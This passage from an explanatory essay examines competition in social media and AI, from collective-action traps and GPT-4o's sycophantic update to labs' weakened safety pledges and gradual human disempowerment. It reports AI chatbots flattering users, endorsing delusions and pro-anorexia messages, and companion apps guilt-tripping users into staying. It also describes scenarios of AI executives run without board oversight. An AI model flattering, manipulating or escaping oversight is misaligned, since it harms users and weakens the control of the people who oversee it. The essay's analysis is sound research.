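These answers are consistent if being left out makes people worse off. Measured against a campus where nobody has TikTok, the average user values having it when everybody else does at −$24, and being the only one without it at −$79, which is $55 lower. Students therefore keep using the app because quitting alone would be worse, and anyone who looked only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok makes students better off. For Instagram, the values are −$6 when everybody has it and −$53 for being the only one without it.

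Not everyone is in this position. Some 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for a collective exit. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that the survey answers and the payments are highly correlated. But the two methods give very different shares of trapped TikTok users, so the averages are safer to rely on than the shares.

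Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether the students just disliked technology companies or other people staring at their phones. People still wanted a large payment to give up map apps together. The students also doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, putting the chance at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so disbelief probably made the result look weaker than it is. The sample is a bigger problem, because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People willing to quit for a month may be unusually tired of the apps.

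The second line of the table suggests that learning that many others feel the same way would help only some of these students. With the full network in place, 92% of TikTok users wanted money to leave. When they imagined that others had been asked to leave too, 72% still did. For Instagram the share fell from 86% to 69%. So most users would stay until everyone had to leave at once, which is why Bursztyn and colleagues compare the trap to a prisoner's dilemma. But the students may have assumed that many of the others would turn the money down, so seeing many people actually leave might have persuaded more of them.

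This trap arises between users, so it could exist even with a single platform. Competition matters less directly, since a company can win customers by making life worse for people who stay away. For example, people without an account can't see comments on TikTok or full threads on X. Breaking up a large platform wouldn't necessarily help, because smaller ones would have the same incentive. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that gets groups of people to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the problem they describe.

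Something similar may be true of how often companies release new products. In a survey reported in a 2023 draft of the study, 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The respondents had nothing at stake in their answers, but they were the people buying the phones.

### How much harm social media does

A product can be a trap without damaging anyone's mental health, so that harm has to be shown separately. The best evidence comes from experiments that pay a randomly chosen group of users to quit. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people who left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections spent more time with family and friends. They also knew less about the news, were less politically polarized and felt somewhat better.

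The 2020 experiment that tracked people's phones was about twenty times as large. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Allcott and colleagues offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the others $25 to stay off for the first week. Afterwards they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

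Mood improved by 0.060 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another) among those who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. The Instagram result is not statistically significant by the usual threshold after correcting for the many outcomes tested. Allcott and Gentzkow (2025), in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, equate the effects to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". This improvement is about a fifth of what the average psychological intervention achieves. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled randomized trials and also found a small benefit, which varied a lot between studies.

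The experiment may understate the effects of social media for two reasons. Many participants moved to other apps, so the experiment partly compared Instagram with TikTok or YouTube. Participants also quit while their friends stayed, which the students in the trap study wanted $47 or more to do. It is a little odd that people want so much money to do something that slightly improves their mood. They may miss news and company in ways that questions about mood don't measure, or they may be wrong about how they will feel.

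The dispute is fiercest over young people, whose mental health has worsened in many Western countries since about 2010, when smartphones were spreading. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, use surveys, company documents and experiments to argue that the platforms are unsafe for teenagers, and also argue that the platforms were a substantial cause of the decline. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, since bullying and sexual blackmail on the platforms may seriously harm many children without explaining a national trend in depression.

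Comparisons between countries do not fit the second claim well. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, found that people under 25 were happier than in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, their life ratings fell by an average of 0.86 points on a ten-point scale. Yet young people use social media in similar ways nearly everywhere. Heavy use is more strongly associated with lower life satisfaction in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but the difference is too small to account for the drop. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, feeling that they belonged at school made four times as much difference as social media did.

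Other researchers doubt there is much effect. *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) reports only a weak link between hours of use and anxiety or depression. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, thinks the link is close to zero after accounting for personality, family and school. In reply, After Babel's *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe* cites a study in which each extra hour of daily use was associated with 13% higher odds of depressive symptoms. That is a correlation, and depression may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

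The disagreement is harder to resolve because experts rely on different sources. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) examined three prominent reports on the subject and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped. The World Happiness Report (2026) published both sides, and its editors conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries but far from all of it. That seems about right, though "important" is a judgment. The large experiments enrolled only adults, and nobody has tested what happens when a whole generation leaves social media.

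Australia may provide such a test. In December 2025 it raised the minimum age on ten platforms from 13 to 16. More than 20 countries have bans or are considering them, according to Hindustan Times' *Can social media bans protect young people’s mental health?* (2026). If teenagers are in a collective trap, a ban has an advantage over advice to log off because it also applies to their friends.

### The GPT-4o update

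Chatbot developers can also train their products on what users like in the moment. OpenAI did so in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. As a result, the model flattered people and agreed with almost anything, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

In the later stages of training, OpenAI has a model answer many prompts, scores the answers for qualities such as correctness and safety, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked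 good when tested separately, together weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery.

The automated test results looked fine, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable test and user results instead.

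The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained publicly, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied some that celebrated hunger. By Sunday OpenAI had accepted that there was a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

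In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Critics of social media make the same complaint about feeds. But the episode is weak evidence about the effects of competition, since OpenAI's account doesn't mention a rival and a monopolist with the same feedback buttons could have made the same mistake.

The quick reversal also shows how this differs from the students' trap. A ChatGPT user who is sick of flattery can switch to another chatbot without losing touch with anyone, so OpenAI risks losing users if it ignores complaints. It also helped that the flattery was crude. A model that flattered more skillfully might have kept its good ratings and never caused a scandal. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such problems even when user tests look good, which would mean giving up some of the popularity those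 tests measure.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, are closer to social media because the conversation is the product. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how six popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies discouraged users from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment.

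The same replies made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them may gain a few more minutes of use today but lose customers later. One of the six apps, which is designed to support well-being, didn't use them at all, so at least one developer has managed without them.

There is less evidence about what long conversations do to people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it was spoken or typed, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

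### What AI customers pay for

AI developers earn money from many customers without competing for their attention. A software firm that uses a model to write code typically pays for the amount of text the model processes, or for each employee's account. It wants the job done quickly and can run the code to see whether it works. An AI developer gains little by flattering such a customer and can lose the business to a rival with a more accurate or cheaper model, so competition here pushes developers towards something the customer wants.

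Consumer subscriptions give chatbot developers mixed incentives. Every reply uses computing power, so a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and chats all evening costs the developer more than one who gets an answer and leaves. But the developer also wants subscribers to renew, and a habit of chatting may make that more likely. Advertising gives developers the same incentive as social media companies to prolong use, because longer conversations have room for more ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026.

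Externalities remain, however, even when customers pay for a model's work. A software firm has little reason to care whether the coding model it uses helps a stranger break into someone else's network, so a developer that delays a release to prevent such misuse may lose the firm's business to a rival.

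## AI companies' safety pledges under competition

By the autumn of 2022, at least two companies had chatbots they had chosen not to release. Google kept its chatbot, LaMDA, from the general public, partly because a chatbot that invents facts could damage its reputation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was and might not want to be the one to start a race. The race began after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

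Google reacted within weeks. Its managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. The announcement contained a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The claim that Google also cut its precautions rests on accounts from current and former employees, who told Bloomberg that testers had asked the company not to launch Bard and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment. The manager replied that a group of senior leaders had approved Bard as a limited experiment.

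This is good evidence that a rival's move can bring a release forward, since Google already had the technology and changed its mind only after ChatGPT appeared. But Google also learned from ChatGPT that millions of people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes. That made a release less risky for Google's reputation, so fear of falling behind may explain only part of the hurry.

### How safety frameworks spread

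Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which tests and safeguards must be in place before it trains or releases a more capable model. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. If it could not do so in time, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

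OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a first version of its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Developers made these pledges even as competition between them grew fiercer, but it is harder to tell whether they keep pledges that would slow them down.

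### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing threats considerably worse, for example by helping people who have basic training produce a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level could create unprecedented threats, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model.

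Under a section on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its requirements for a kind of capability if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stricter. This provision is narrower than the admission Harris attributed to OpenAI, that it will not hold back dangerous capabilities if other labs show no restraint.

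OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that a careless rival would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. OpenAI does not mention lost customers. Critics still think the clause invites a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats from advanced AI.

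The critics have a point that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a major biological attack by 2 percentage points. OpenAI's model, without safeguards, might add only 0.2 points, because most would-be attackers can already use the rival's. OpenAI could reasonably call that increase small. But if five developers each added 0.2 points by the same reasoning, the total would be a full point. The rule that OpenAI must stay stricter than the rival also offers little protection if the rival has no safeguards.

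A rival may also affect OpenAI's standards in a less visible way. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not separately require itself to disclose that judgment, and its leadership makes the final decision whatever the group recommends.

In 2018, OpenAI made a contrasting promise that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The two promises are compatible because the older one concerns a careful rival and the newer one a careless rival, but both make OpenAI's conduct depend on what it believes about the rival.

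### Anthropic's withdrawal of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contains the pledge to pause. It separates the precautions Anthropic intends to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The industry-wide precautions include protection against theft by well-resourced attackers and a strong argument, before a developer proceeds, that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

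Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge also had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent precautions. Anthropic had this clause on careless rivals, though only in a footnote, six months before OpenAI published one.

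| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Full safeguards | Full safeguards | Safeguards that Anthropic expects to manage alone |
| If a rival is careless | May lower its safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Need not add the stronger safeguards |
| If all close rivals are careful | Safeguards stay in place | Safeguards stay in place | Must match them for its most capable models, and delay if necessary |
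| What it owes the public | Must press the US government to regulate | Must announce the change | Must publish a risk report every three to six months |

The new policy's other promise to delay applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to how the leader behaves in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the size of its lead determines how much safety it can maintain without being overtaken. The promise to match careful rivals is what a player in an assurance game would offer. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous.

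Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pledge is that the danger depends on all developers together. It says that if the careful ones stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because it expected to face this choice in the future.

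Anthropic's other reasons have less to do with rivals. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are already out. Anthropic also cites a political climate hostile to regulation, and a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible". A developer without competitors would have run into the same problems with testing and security.

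Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but he grants that readers could easily have thought it was a binding promise. A reader commenting on his piece at LessWrong objected that an earlier text on such commitments had promised delays "if needed", and thought it would be odd if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

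Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit pledge would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would also have shown the world, at Anthropic's own expense, that the danger was serious. A report explaining why Anthropic is going ahead despite a risk it considers too high would not have the same effect. Williams and Freund also think a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for laws to solve it.

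They prefer an honest statement to a pledge that Anthropic would probably not have kept. The old policy gave the company a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold, since such a finding could force it to stop. That seems right, but an honest statement does not replace the safeguard that Anthropic gave up. The company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must seek outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

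### What happened to testing

Changes in policy matter only if they affect what companies do, and here the documents show less than the critics allege. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has not lowered any precautions already in place. The precautions it introduced in May 2025, including filters that block questions about chemical and biological weapons, remain in force.

Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy, according to its change log. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months of improvements to a model to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams run frequent tests instead of better ones. In May 2025, when it first had to meet its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, such as employees skilled enough to steal a model. It argued that the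 main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, not from theft. Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic mentioned no competitor in either. The timing of the second change is still awkward, because weakening the standard just as it came into force saved the company some work.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that new training methods let the company improve models more often, so it has built automated tests that can keep up. Experts still do slower "deep dives", partly to check the automated results. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes the purpose of the automated tests as speeding up product development. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, saying it didn't meet the criteria for severe harm, and now handles it through rules on how people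 may use its products. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing because the framework's first version had covered models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief.

The more serious claims come from people inside the companies. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with months in the past. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. A shorter test may be worse or just faster, and to tell which, an outsider would need to know what the testers left out and what they would have found.

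### How competition could reward safety

Competition can also push companies to take more precautions, and Anthropic has based much of its strategy on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress, Anthropic's chief executive describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top.

Several pressures could give competing AI companies reason to make their products safer. Customers may pay more for a system that doesn't leak their data. Insurers can charge careful companies less, courts can make careless ones pay for the damage they cause, and regulators can keep unsafe products off the market. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why drug companies, which also gain from releasing products early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think it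 is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers already make those companies bear most of the cost of unsafe products.

These incentives are weaker in AI. A customer can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. After a large enough disaster, neither the company nor its insurer could pay for the damage. The incentives would be weaker still if one sudden advance could decide the race.

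Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, work out when it is rational for a company to cooperate, which here means developing AI responsibly. Let a be its payoff if both companies cooperate, b if only it does, c if only its rival does, and d if neither does. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

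Five changes make this more likely: more trust (a higher p), a larger shared gain (a), a smaller loss from being the only one to cooperate (a higher b), a smaller advantage from exploiting a careful rival (a lower c), and a worse result when everyone is careless (a lower d).

The payoffs in the assurance game described earlier were a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1, so a developer had to be more than 50% sure that its rival would keep its pledge. That threshold falls to 33% if customers reward careful companies enough to raise a to 5, if fines reduce c to 2, or if insurance or government contracts raise b to 0.5.

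Askell and colleagues list mistaken beliefs among the obstacles to cooperation, and suggest that companies may overestimate how far their interests conflict. Public understanding matters to the race to the top because customers and courts can punish carelessness only if they can recognize it. But public understanding works better when someone can enforce safety standards. In Askell and colleagues' comparison of two industries that regulate themselves, the American nuclear operators' organization has done better than the chemical industry's program, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties.

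Amodei puts more weight on recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could be a strong incentive, because skilled researchers are scarce and every developer wants the same ones.

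Amodei gives no figures or named examples for recruits' effect on other companies. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that candidates may cite a safety practice because they think it will help them get hired at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it. The overestimate doesn't bother him much, since the effects are usually good. He is more worried that Anthropic has to compete at the frontier to have this influence, which encourages others to go faster. Amodei concedes that a leading company raises others' standards more but also accelerates the field. He adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which Mowshowitz considers a reason not to try to lead.

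### Which practices spread

There is direct evidence that rivals copy each other's precautions. In the framework that contains its clause on careless rivals, OpenAI says its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Anthropic says some companies have also introduced filters for biological weapons similar to its own. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish frameworks, so publication, which began as one company's choice, no longer depends entirely on goodwill.

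Even so, it's hard to tell how much of this was due to competition for recruits and customers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks, and several did so over the following year. Pressure from governments may explain those cases better than Anthropic's example does.

The practices that spread were mostly ones a company could adopt without delaying a model for long. A company can write a framework or publish a report while training continues, and Anthropic found the cost of its filters and related safeguards reasonable. The pledges that Anthropic withdrew or made conditional could have stopped it from training or releasing a model, or required security that a company might be unable to afford on its own. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match competitors' better safeguards if the cost is comparable, but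 it will "not necessarily delay" a model to do so.

This fits the idea that competition allows cheap precautions and discourages expensive ones, but it also fits the simpler idea that companies dislike expense. Copying can also weaken pledges. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's decision to justify weaker promises of their own, without adding the reports that came with it.

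### Whether competition was the cause

A changed pledge is weak evidence that competition reduces safety, because several causes would produce the same change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes race dynamics, which push companies to release systems before testing them enough, from indifference, which leads companies to accept known risks for profit. An indifferent monopolist would also want to drop an expensive promise, and so might a careful company that had learned its tests didn't work.

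The reasons companies give for weakening a safety pledge don't establish that competition was the cause. "Our rivals left us no choice" sounds better than "it would have cost too much", so a company might say it whether or not it is true. A pledge's public wording is also weak evidence of how a company would behave under pressure. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause under its old policy. If they were right, the new version changed what Anthropic admits more than how it would act.

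Comparing releases that faced different amounts of competition would be more convincing. Suppose a developer's tests of its public models fell from 60 days to 20 after a strong rival appeared, while its tests of similar models for internal use fell from 60 to 50. Better automation should have shortened both, so it might account for 10 of the 40 days lost for public models. The other 30 would be hard to explain without the pressure to launch. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a company may also hurry an internal model that helps its researchers work faster.

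Surprise launches by rivals would also help researchers tell whether competition weakens safety testing, because a rival's release date normally has nothing to do with whether a developer's own model is ready. If a developer repeatedly dropped planned tests or overruled its testers in the weeks after such launches, but not at other times, competition would be the likely cause. Researchers would also have to check whether the reduced testing missed problems that users later discovered. Developers know when each test began, what it covered and who objected, and could publish most of this without revealing how they build their models.

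## Gradual loss of human influence as firms and states adopt AI

Competition could lead to an outcome people don't want even if developers kept all their safety pledges and every AI system did what its operator asked. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) observe that firms, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI takes over these roles, people may lose the influence that came with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss gradual disempowerment and think it could be permanent and might even end in human extinction.

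### Firms that no longer need workers

In an invented example, ten firms in a town each sell goods worth $1 million a year and employ 20 people at $40,000 each. An AI system then comes on the market that can do the work of a firm's 20 employees for $500,000 a year. The first firm to replace its staff can cut prices by 15% and still make more money than before. The other firms have to match its prices, and any that keeps its staff makes a loss. They all switch, and competition pushes prices down until each firm earns what it did at the start.

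| Thousands of dollars a year | Before AI | First firm to replace its staff | Firm that keeps its staff and matches the price | Every firm, once all have switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 850 | 850 | 700 |
| Wages | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Payment for AI | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Other costs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Profit | 100 | 250 | −50 | 100 |

Each firm gained by replacing its staff, whatever the others did, yet the owners have no more dollars than before. Goods are 30% cheaper, but the town's 200 workers have lost their combined earnings of $8 million. Total demand need not collapse, because the firms' $7 million in revenue becomes income for their owners, the AI supplier and their other suppliers. If they spend it, it buys as much as $10 million did at the old prices. But the firms will now make what a few owners want to buy, rather than what the workers' 200 households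 wanted.

The town's 25% tax on wages used to raise $2 million and now raises nothing. If the AI supplier has hardly any costs, the same tax on its income and the firms' profits would bring in $1.5 million, which buys slightly more than the $2 million did. The town can afford the same services, but it used to depend on 200 taxpayers and now gets five-sixths of its revenue from one company. Workers who object to how the town spends the money can no longer strike, while the AI supplier can threaten to leave. This loss of influence is an externality because no firm had reason to count it when replacing its staff.

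### States that no longer need taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole countries. A government funded by its citizens' taxes gains when they earn more, so it has a selfish reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. Governments funded by oil have less reason to, and many oil-rich countries are poorer and less free than their income would suggest. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect an "intelligence curse" in countries where AI produces most of the wealth, and think it would be worse, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army.

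Oil states differ widely, however. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which makes the same comparison, exaggerates when it says most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine quote research on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and each kept a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The quoted researchers think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt this fear would protect people from an AI-rich autocracy, which could use AI to spot a revolt early and autonomous drones to defeat it.

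Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and it has since saved over $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but strong democracies did not. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the resource curse. The same evidence suggests that democracy may often be enough, at least while people still staff the government.

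AI may also earn its owners less than oil does. A model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better or cheaper one, whereas an oil field keeps its value when someone finds another far away. If several suppliers competed in the invented town, the price of AI would fall towards its cost, and most of the gain would go to buyers who could still afford the goods. The AI suppliers would have less power over the town, but the workers would not get their wages back.

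### Culture and the links between the three

The cultural part of the argument is more speculative. In the past, a group whose beliefs made its members stop working or raising children grew weaker and lost ground to others. If machines do the work, such a group may stay rich, so this check on harmful beliefs disappears. AI systems would also write more of what people read, and would increasingly write for each other as they began to work together. Ideas could then spread because they suit machines or the companies that run them.

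People might begin to lose influence well before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Such teams may win customers if they are faster, even if their work reflects their members' values less well.

Each of the three changes makes the other two harder to reverse. Voters might try to tax AI companies and share out the money, but a government that depends on those companies will hesitate to upset them. People without an income can't organize an effective boycott or fund a campaign. Anyone who tries to persuade the public has to compete with AI-written material that the companies can produce in any quantity. One of Kulveit's co-authors worries most that people will come to believe they should hand power to AI as quickly as possible, because they would then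 not want to reverse any of the changes.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why the three systems wouldn't instead keep each other working well, since they start out in fairly good shape. A responsive government can tax AI profits and pay them out, and people with money can support media they trust. The answer depends on which system changes first. Competition can transform a company in a year or two, but tax laws and constitutions take much longer to change, so the economic pressure may arrive before the political response.

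### Earlier versions of the argument

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. A multipolar failure is a disaster that results from many AI systems and organizations interacting, with no single one responsible. In one of Critch's stories, companies put AI systems in charge and trade mostly with one another. At first, each board meets its AI chief executive regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. Each board wishes the others would keep their meetings, but it would fall behind its competitors if it were the only one that did. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

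Critch adds the idea of a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that reaches the same result whoever takes part. If one board insists on keeping its meetings, a faster company takes its customers and the result is the same. Persuading a single board therefore achieves little, and the boards need an agreement that binds all of them.

Readers of the post asked why companies would let people starve if their AI systems were still trying to serve the shareholders. Keeping everyone alive would cost a very rich economy almost nothing. Critch agrees that the cost would be tiny in the long run, but he thinks companies that ignored human needs could gain a decisive lead early on. He also objects to treating alignment as all or nothing. An AI that follows people's wishes in 9,999 decisions out of 10,000 has practically no chance of doing so in a million decisions in a row. How much this matters depends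 on whether mistakes build up or someone corrects them.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explains how AI systems themselves might change through natural selection. This process can happen without genes, wherever things vary, pass on their features and differ in how widely they spread. AI models meet these conditions because developers build new models on the designs that did well and abandon the rest. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands an AI's influence at people's expense, whatever the AI's intentions. For example, an AI might help researchers build models that are smarter but harder to understand. The researchers would keep using it because it gets results, and people would lose a little control with each new model.

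But selection doesn't always favor selfish traits. When people bred dogs from wolves, the traits that spread were mostly ones people liked. Customers will likewise avoid an AI if they can tell it works against them. They have much less reason to avoid one that serves them well but harms others, and Hendrycks's argument is most convincing for traits that cause this kind of harm.

### Wages, property, votes and loyal AI

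Earlier automation also replaced workers, but wages rose in the long run. Machines made cloth cheaper, and people spent the savings on other things, which created jobs that the machines couldn't do. If AI can do the new jobs too, people may still find work, but employers won't pay them much more than the AI would cost. If an AI does an hour's work for $2, a person can earn roughly $2 at most for that hour, except where customers insist on a human. Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers, but they ask who will pay for the schools. This argument assumes that AI becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. If AI remains poor at many jobs, the history of automation is a much better guide to what will happen to wages.

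Davidson accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people will still own the companies. In the invented town, all the money that used to go to workers goes to other people or back to customers as lower prices, and none goes to AI systems. Even if AI systems earned something, he argues, governments could tax it at more than 50%. He therefore expects wealth and power to be concentrated in a small group of people, not lost to humanity altogether.

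The small group of owners might well prefer this outcome to the alternatives, even though it would be worse for third parties, who could include nearly everyone else. The owners would then have no reason to join an agreement to prevent it, so the remedies differ from those for an outcome that nobody wants.

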